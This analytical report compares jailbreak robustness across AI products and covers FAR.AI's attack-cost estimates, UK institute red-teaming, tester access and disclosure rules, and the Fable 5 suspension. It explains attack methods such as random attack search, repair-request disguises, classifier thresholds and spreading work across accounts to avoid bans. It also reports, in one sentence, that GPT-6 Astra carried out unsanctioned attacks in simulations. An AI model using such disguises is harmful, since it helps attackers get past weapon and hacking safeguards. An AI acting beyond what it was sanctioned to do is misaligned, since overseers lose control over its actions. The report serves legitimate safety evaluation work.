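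The older Claude and GPT models also had no universal jailbreaks in the test, so the results differ more between companies than between model generations. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was not safer overall than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number.

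#### Where the products blocked plain requests

When Timm and colleagues sent the goals without disguise, they also recorded how often the product rejected a request before the model started to answer. This table averages the rejection rates across their two sets of goals.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
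| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Hacking | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

In nine of the 20 combinations, the product blocked more than 80% of plain requests at this stage, and random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the nine. In eight of the other 11, it found at least one universal jailbreak. These results are some of the best outside evidence that separate input checks help, although companies that install them may also train their models to refuse more reliably.

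The three exceptions all involve GPT-5.6 Sol, where most plain requests about chemical weapons, nuclear material and explosives reached the model. No attack was universal in those domains, so something later in the product must have stopped enough of the attacks. For nuclear material and explosives, it was most likely the model's own refusals, because OpenAI describes classifiers only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. FAR.AI's score of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflects the whole product and only partly its classifiers.

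In chemistry, Grok 4.5 blocked 39% of the plainly worded requests, but random search still found universal jailbreaks. A check that recognises some plainly worded requests may do little against disguised ones.

### How much does a jailbreak cost?

FAR.AI publishes two kinds of cost estimate, which are easy to confuse. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Since the search found 63, this implies total spending of about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the roughly 1,000 attacks tried. An attacker who tried attacks from the same pool in random order and stopped at the first success would make about 16 attempts and spend about $58 on average.

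The equivalent total for Gemini 3.1 Pro is about $5,000. Gemini's universal jailbreaks cost nearly five times as much to find, mainly because they were 3.5 times rarer but also because the cost per attack was higher.

The second estimate models an attacker who wants one jailbreak for one domain and has to be confident that it works. The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. A candidate that passes this screen gets up to 103 tests in total. That number gives an 80% chance of accepting an attack that works 85% of the time, and only a 5% chance of accepting one that works exactly 75% of the time. The expected cost is:

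cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × R

Here c is the average price of a request and s is the share of candidates that pass the screen. N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is roughly how many would pass both tests, so N/W is the number the attacker expects to try. R corrects for near-duplicates. If ten successful attacks are small variations on one idea, FAR.AI treats them as fewer than ten separate weaknesses and raises the cost.

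That correction is debatable. An attacker drawing at random from this pool would find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten different attacks. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with a different pool, which might not contain the one idea that works.

#### The estimate reworked for Grok 4.5

FAR.AI also calculates the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and gives every candidate the full test. The table compares the two attackers in the four domains where random search found universal jailbreaks.

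| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Hacking | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Take chemical weapons on Grok 4.5. Without the screen, each candidate takes 103 requests, so the other parts of the formula must multiply to $719 / 103, or about $7. With the screen, the total is $102, which means about 14.6 requests per candidate. Solving 8 + 95s = 14.6 gives s ≈ 0.07, so about 7% of candidates pass the screen and the attacker drops the other 93% after eight requests. (This assumes the screen rarely rejects a good attack. One that works 75% of the time would pass it 97% of the time.)

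The first round of the random search alone sent 40,000 attack attempts to Grok 4.5, and the whole search cost about $3,650, so each attempt cost at most about 9 cents. At that price, the remaining $7 would cover at least 76 candidates, including the allowance for near-duplicates. At 14.6 requests per candidate, that is about 1,100 requests, which a script could send in an afternoon.

#### The $14,000 floor

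Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, W would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead sets W to 3, the upper limit at 95% confidence after 1,000 failures. It reports the resulting cost as "more than $14,200" for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini.

The published formula doesn't seem to support the $14,200 figure for an attacker who uses the screen. With W = 3, the attacker expects to try about 334 candidates. Running the full test on each one would take about 34,400 requests, so $14,200 works out to 41 cents per request. If almost every candidate fails the screen after eight requests, the attacker needs only about 2,700 requests, which would cost about $1,100 at the same price.

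FAR.AI reports the same cost, $14,200, for both attackers, even though the screen cuts the cost by a factor of 5 to 11 everywhere else. It also reports $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5, where a request costs at most 9 cents. The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI applied one ceiling to every case where it found nothing.

This affects the headline cost spread of "over a hundredfold" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement of July 29, but not the ranking. If the floor for Fable 5 is about $1,100 for an attacker who screens, the evidence shows only that the gap between Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 is at least about 5 to 11 times. The true gap could be far larger, because the pool may contain no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

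Cost estimates for single domains are less reliable than the ranking of models. According to the launch statement, hacking was Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the second estimate it is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The statement also wrongly describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and most of the jailbreaks it found worked in only one domain.

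FAR.AI says the prices apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit. They exclude the time and skill it took to build the toolkit, so a beginner could not get the same result for $58.

### How long does a ranking last?

A separate ranking supports FAR.AI's ordering. F5, which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026). This agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's result came from its choice of questions or graders.

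Rankings can change quickly, however. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third behind two Claude models. FAR.AI's July results also predate GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't cover the strongest products available in December 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including jailbreaks from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of training. But OpenAI tested its own model without the classifiers, so its result can't replace a new run of FAR.AI's test on the whole product.

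### Why did the institute succeed where FAR.AI failed?

The institute and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of each other and got opposite results. Their tests differed in at least four ways.

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Experts who changed their approach as they learned | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance |
| Access | Policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live verdicts | The public interface |
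| Timing | Rounds before launch, with fixes in between | The week after launch |
| Tasks | Included long hacking tasks with many steps | Single requests, sometimes with a scripted follow-up |

Timing could explain part of the difference. Before FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks the institute reported. A fix can be very effective against a known attack. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after the company added countermeasures. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the institute kept finding new jailbreaks after earlier fixes.

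The ability to adapt probably matters most, because an expert can work out why an attack failed and try something else, which a fixed attack can't do. Privileged access makes this faster by showing the expert which check fired and why, but it isn't essential. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 could not see inside the classifiers, and one team still found a universal jailbreak.

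This remains a judgement, because nobody has published a test that changes only one of these conditions. The most useful test would give the institute's experts an ordinary customer account for GPT-5.6 Sol and record how much longer they took. If they still succeeded within a day or two, that would suggest OpenAI gains little protection from keeping its policies and verdicts secret.

Suppose a skilled attacker charges $200 an hour and needs ten hours to break a well-defended product. The jailbreak costs $2,000, far less than FAR.AI's $14,200 floor, but that floor applies only to attacks drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool.

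The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and the model returned on July 1 with that jailbreak addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its finding of no universal jailbreaks is not evidence that the June report was mistaken.

### Relative and absolute robustness

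FAR.AI's results are strong evidence of which products are harder to break than others, because every company faced the same attacks, goals and graders. A company with a good score can fairly say that its product is ahead of its rivals. A poor score is also informative by itself, because it shows that attacks already work against the product.

No system the institute has reported on so far has withstood a capable attacker. Its results are much more useful for judging whether a product can do so than for choosing between products. The 2025 report doesn't name the companies, and the time an expert needs to get past a product's safeguards depends on the expert and what they already know. A buyer could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had better safeguards than Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and that a skilled team could still get past them.

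The two bodies also disagree somewhat about how much strong safeguards on one product help. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's security depends on the leading model with the weakest safeguards. The institute accepts that dangerous abilities will become cheaper and harder to contain, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay this and give governments and defenders time to prepare.

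Which argument applies depends on what the products with weaker safeguards can do. If only Fable 5 can help with a necessary step in making a weapon, its safeguards protect against that step until a poorly guarded model catches up. If Grok 4.5 can already help just as well, an attacker has little reason to spend time on Fable 5. FAR.AI's test can't distinguish these cases, because its graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant but not whether it is correct. Timm and colleagues plan to measure more of the models' actual ability in later versions of the test.

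## Who gets access to test, and on what terms?

When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could see OpenAI's policy wording and the classifiers' live verdicts, while FAR.AI had only paid public access. Developers decide who gets which kind of access, and this limits what a test can establish. This table lists the main kinds, roughly from least to most access.

| Access | What it lets a tester conclude | Example |
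|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether an attack gets past all the safeguards together | FAR.AI's comparison of four companies |
| Account exempt from bans | How many attempts and flags it takes to develop an attack | UK institute at OpenAI, 2025 |
| Bounty with feedback | Whether many paid attackers can meet the developer's definition of success | Anthropic's first bounty programme |
| Version without safeguards | How much dangerous ability the safeguards hold back | UK and US institutes at Anthropic |
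| Classifier scores and policy text | How close a blocked attack came, and which misses are errors | UK and US institutes at Anthropic |
| Joint work before release | Whether a fix survives the next attack | UK institute and OpenAI on GPT-5.6 |

The levels overlap, and government institutes usually get several at once. A bounty can also come with a special account. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people in its biology bounty get free access, for authorised red-teaming only, to a model that matches the company's latest one and has the live classifiers attached.

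### What the deeper levels add

OpenAI turned off its account-banning system while the UK institute (AISI) tested its biology safeguards in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) This let the testers finish attacks that would have gotten a customer banned, and see how many flags they set off. By the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have gotten a real attacker banned.

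Suppose an attack takes 600 flagged messages to develop, and the company bans an account after 30 flags. The attacker needs 20 accounts. That is an obstacle if each account requires a new phone number and payment card, but a small one for someone who can buy stolen accounts cheaply. A tester whose account is banned after 30 flags would learn only that 30 were not enough. The attacker also needs the 20 accounts only to develop the attack. The finished jailbreak may set off few flags, and its inventor can share it with others.

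Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded. The institutes could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against more protected ones. They could also use a helpful-only version to judge how good a jailbroken answer was.

OpenAI let the UK institute test with selected safeguards switched off, which helps testers work out which safeguard stopped an attack. If an attack fails against the full product but works with the output check off, the output check was stopping it.

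Anthropic also gave government testers direct access to classifier scores, along with details of its architecture, known weaknesses and specific prohibited requests. Finding a weakness with this much help doesn't show much about how soon a customer would find it. But a tester's failure despite this help is much better evidence of a strong safeguard than failure by an outsider without it.

Testers who work with a company can also attack its fixes. OpenAI and the UK institute met about once a week from May to August 2025, and OpenAI built custom versions of its system in response to the institute's findings. More than a dozen vulnerability reports led to fixes, including changes to the product's software, policy enforcement and classifier training. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the government testers found a universal jailbreak, instead of patching that single attack. An outsider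 might have found the same jailbreak, but would not have known whether Anthropic had patched it or restructured its safeguards.

### The risks of testing without permission

Anyone can buy an account and start testing, but the terms of service usually forbid it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms for popular systems, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaking and other ways of bypassing safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that the ban applied even to researchers assessing threats to US national security.

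The most likely penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images copied other people's work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. A researcher who uses the same account for other projects loses much more than the subscription fee.

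Lawsuits are less likely but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical controls on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues concede that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to attacks on AI models is complicated, and most of their examples of legal threats come from older kinds of security research. Their closest AI example is a court filing in which OpenAI argued that the *New York Times* had, in effect, hacked its model while researching a copyright claim.

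In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not bring criminal charges against people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A tester who gets a chatbot to describe a nerve agent has not broken into anybody's computer, so it is unclear whether the test counts as security research.

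Longpre and colleagues drew much of their evidence on deterrence from informal discussions with other people who test AI systems. They note that this excludes anyone whom legal uncertainty deterred entirely, so the real effect may be larger. They also saw many researchers choose Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own computers without risking an account suspension. Researchers can't do this with a classifier built into a product, so these safeguards are the riskiest to test, even though they most need outside testing.

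### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit voluntarily to two protections. The first, a legal safe harbour, would keep companies from suing people for good-faith research that follows responsible disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect the same people from losing their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024.

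Criminals could also call themselves researchers, but under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, which someone can check afterwards. A person who publishes a dangerous exploit or breaks the law loses the protection. This answer is convincing for the legal promise, since the threat of a lawsuit over terms of service was never likely to stop a terrorist.

The proposal is less convincing for account bans. Exempting researchers from them removes a real safeguard, and checking someone's conduct afterwards is too late if they have already obtained instructions for a weapon. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and answer for any misuse. For weapons-related tests, this seems much safer than their other option, restoring accounts on appeal.

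They also wanted someone other than the company to decide what counts as good faith. Two years later, Anthropic still made that decision itself. In its security bounty policy of May 7, 2026, it promises not to sue people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". The policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is doubtful whether the promise covers them.

OpenAI acted sooner, extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in its announcement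 but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the terms.

### Where a tester can report a jailbreak

The main programmes for jailbreaks have very different rules.

| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | No jailbreak, even a fixed one, without consent |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
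| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Anyone | None | The finding, after agreeing on timing with Anthropic |

The two biology programmes pay well but require confidentiality. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal anything about the classifiers, the questions or the models. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. If it reports only that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a participant who came close to finding one cannot say so without permission.

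Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, launched after the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, has much looser rules. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe it as unpaid and open to anyone, with no non-disclosure agreement. Finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise these terms but suspect that Anthropic offered them because of government pressure, not because cyberattacks are more dangerous than biological weapons. The timing supports their suspicion, although Anthropic could argue that a published biology jailbreak would do more harm.

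Most developers have nothing comparable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme. The two companies with jailbreak bounties exclude jailbreaks from their more general bounties. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March but left jailbreaks to private campaigns.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback buttons, which let them complain about one answer but not describe a technique. They have an interest in the matter because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the published rules, which anyone can check, support their main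 complaint.

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may be true of a model's own refusals, but the argument is weaker for separate classifiers, which a company can sometimes retrain within a day, as Sangfor did. A better reason for excluding jailbreaks is that people would send in thousands of trivial ones, such as OpenAI's example of getting a model to use rude language. A company could filter these out by accepting only techniques that work across many dangerous questions.

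Anthropic has a form for reporting universal biology jailbreaks, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, and its security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But neither channel is a substitute for a programme with clear legal protection and a promise to respond.

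### What governments can see

The UK institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. The US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also first gained access through agreements rather than a law. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that both companies agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. Both institutes later tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out.

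On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for 30 days before deployment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or advance clearance. However, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" and points to the institutions it sets up, including classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency will run.

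The White House said on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By early September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The document was still unpublished as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government tests a product's safeguards under this framework or only the model's abilities.

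Anthropic made a more specific promise on June 30, when the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give selected US government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, and provide computing power. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so officials can test them independently. These are public promises by one company, which presumably decides for itself which models qualify, and they don't commit anyone to publishing the results.

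#### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing. But the documentation rule that Longpre and colleagues quote refers to "internal and/or external" testing, so the Act itself does not guarantee that outsiders take part.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out further commitments for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator despite searching early. They also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

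The code comes close to the 2024 safe-harbour proposal. Signatories that give evaluators access agree not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk. The code therefore offers less protection to outsiders with ordinary accounts.

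In both the US and the EU, no independent group has a general legal right to the scores, policy text or unguarded model behind a particular product. Testers face the most firmly binding terms, because terms of service and non-disclosure agreements are contracts. Government testing has also become less voluntary for developers since June, when the US government showed that it could use export controls to force a model offline. A company that refused to let officials test its next model would have to consider that possibility.

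### Independence and depth

Testers with the deepest access depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI did special engineering work to give the UK institute its access, and a developer could decline to do such work next time. Testers who expect to need access again therefore have a reason to soften their criticism.

Some of what has been published fits this worry. When Anthropic and OpenAI described the joint work in September 2025, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST, the US agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, each ran to only a few paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' own posts. UK AISI's 2025 report on safeguards did not name the models. In June 2026, the public learned from Anthropic's announcement, not from a published test report, that the US center considered Fable 5's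 safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

Some unfavourable findings have been made public, however. OpenAI itself published the UK AI Security Institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6. In September 2026, the institute published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That test concerned the model's behaviour rather than its classifiers, but it shows that the institute will criticise a named partner in public. Confidentiality may therefore be a bigger problem than reluctance to criticise. An institute that knows a product's policy text and scores cannot fully explain a weakness without revealing them.

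Testers without special access can publish more freely, but they aren't always fully independent. FAR.AI ranked the companies publicly and does pre-release testing for many of them. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for fixes. Researchers without such contacts may get no answer, and Longpre and colleagues heard that admission to access programmes could depend on knowing someone at the company.

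The two kinds of test work best together. A public-access test can show that a safeguard fails, and the developer cannot easily suppress the result, but only a deeper test can show why it failed or whether the repair worked. Developers could make the deeper tests much more credible by agreeing beforehand that the tester will publish a few facts whatever the outcome, such as the number of rounds, the hours spent and the number of universal jailbreaks found.

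### The case for keeping live weaknesses secret

Keeping a jailbreak secret is easy to justify while it still works. Posting it online before it is fixed would let anyone use a technique that may have taken hundreds of hours of skilled work to develop. Exploiting a published software flaw often still takes skill, but using a published jailbreak may only require copying and pasting it. The same technique may also work on other companies' products, which might take longer to fix.

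Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and propose a limited embargo like those in cybersecurity, where researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to repair a flaw before publishing. Under their proposal, people who found a flaw could tell governments and other affected companies about it during the embargo. Afterwards they could describe the work in general terms while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret.

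A permanent ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify. Keeping the technique secret has some safety value, because a fix may block one version of an attack and miss a close variation. But that reason does not apply to disclosing that a jailbreak existed, how long it took to find, or how many days it took to fix. Those facts help attackers little, and the public needs them to judge whether a safeguard is improving.

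An embargo is more complicated when one jailbreak affects several companies, because it should last until the slowest of them has a fix. In cybersecurity, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has handled such cases since 1988. It takes in reports, contacts the affected companies and publishes advisories after the fix. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre. The tool will help only if developers respond to the reports the centre forwards, and nothing yet obliges them to respond.

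## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

AI developers and governments have no agreed standard for rating how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026, a dispute over one report took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. US officials treated the report as a national security matter, but Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same things. An outside expert who read the report concluded that it didn't describe a bypass.

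### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep that ability from the general public.

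Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past those safeguards, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model down, and on June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls. The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. The government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model before. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

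On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the report contained

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

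Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, to review the report. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Her post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes tests on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws the researchers had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would fix it. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs.

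These two accounts may describe the same output from Fable 5. A script that tests a repair usually has to try to trigger the flaw, so running it on the unrepaired software can show that the flaw is exploitable. If the exploit demonstration was one of these test scripts, the two sides mainly disagree about what the code is for.

### Four assessments of the same report

The government has said little in public about its technical reasoning. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The best case for acting quickly is that officials couldn't know how extensive the failure was. If one company could get past the safeguards within days of launch, others might already have done so and obtained much more.

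That uncertainty could justify a short pause, but the order was poorly suited to the risk. It left Americans free to use the model, though an American criminal could exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, whose few users already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block.

Anthropic at first called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". After reviewing the report, it tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

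This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which are probably easier to find than flaws that everyone has missed, so their tests were unlikely to reveal an ability unique to Fable 5. A harder test would apply the same bypass to code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

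Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that a model that helps them is working as intended. Fortune (2026) instead reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. The difference matters because someone has to decide how serious the jailbreak was only if the researchers did bypass a safeguard.

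One difficulty with Moussouris's position is that Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in the code, then in effect revealed them when asked to fix it. One of those responses must have been a mistake. In her view it was the refusal, so the researchers would have worked around a false positive.

Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes, but Anthropic did choose her as a reviewer. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts joined her in an open letter against the controls. Their support shows how much defenders valued the model, but it adds little evidence about the bypass, because the other signatories had apparently not read the report.

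CNAS took no position on how severe the bypass was. It mainly criticized the government for having no standing process to assess severity. It also pointed to a finding that got much less attention. According to Anthropic's own system card, the UK AI Security Institute developed within hours a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single exchanges, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

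On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That is consistent with the UK finding if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. Still, a jailbreak that keeps working through long tasks sounds more serious than the one in the Amazon report, but the Amazon report led to the suspension.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor relies on its safety margin: it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With a larger margin, a disguise has to change a dangerous request's score more before the request gets through.

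Suppose a classifier scores a request to find a common type of flaw at 0.3 and a request to write an exploit at 0.7. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers both scores by 0.15. If the classifier blocks scores above 0.6, the exploit request now scores 0.55 and gets through. If it blocks scores above 0.2, it still blocks the exploit request, and only the request about the common flaw gets through, with a score of 0.15. The attacker gets past the classifier in both cases but gains much less in the second.

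Anthropic uses the margin to separate three kinds of jailbreak. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | What gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Finding a flaw that free tools also find |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Writing exploits for one type of flaw |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Most stages of a cyberattack |

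Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do little with them. It placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in the minor category.

The margin protects much less against a disguise that makes a dangerous request look completely ordinary. If the exploit request's score fell from 0.7 to 0.1, it would get through at either threshold. A request to repair code is a likely disguise, because a repair can require the same knowledge as an attack.

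Whether everything in the Amazon report belongs in the margin is also debatable. Anthropic's July list of cybersecurity uses puts fixing known flaws under benign use, and finding flaws that other tools can find under low-risk dual use. But the report's one exploit demonstration seems closer to exploit development, which the list treats as high-risk. Anthropic can still argue that the bypass is minor because weaker models wrote the same code, but that argument depends on what other models can do rather than on the margin.

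### The fix and the US institute's verdict

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company did not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. The figure shows that Anthropic blocked this technique, but it is little evidence about other ways of presenting an attack as a repair.

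The fix caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right that ordinary users would be worse off. On July 2, she published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

Anthropic later relaxed part of the restriction. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, the safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as before but will allow some vulnerability discovery, which Anthropic already allowed with Opus 5.

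According to Anthropic, the US institute CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published a report of its own, so the public doesn't know which attacks its researchers tried, how long they spent, or what they compared the safeguards with. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, which may explain the lack of a report.

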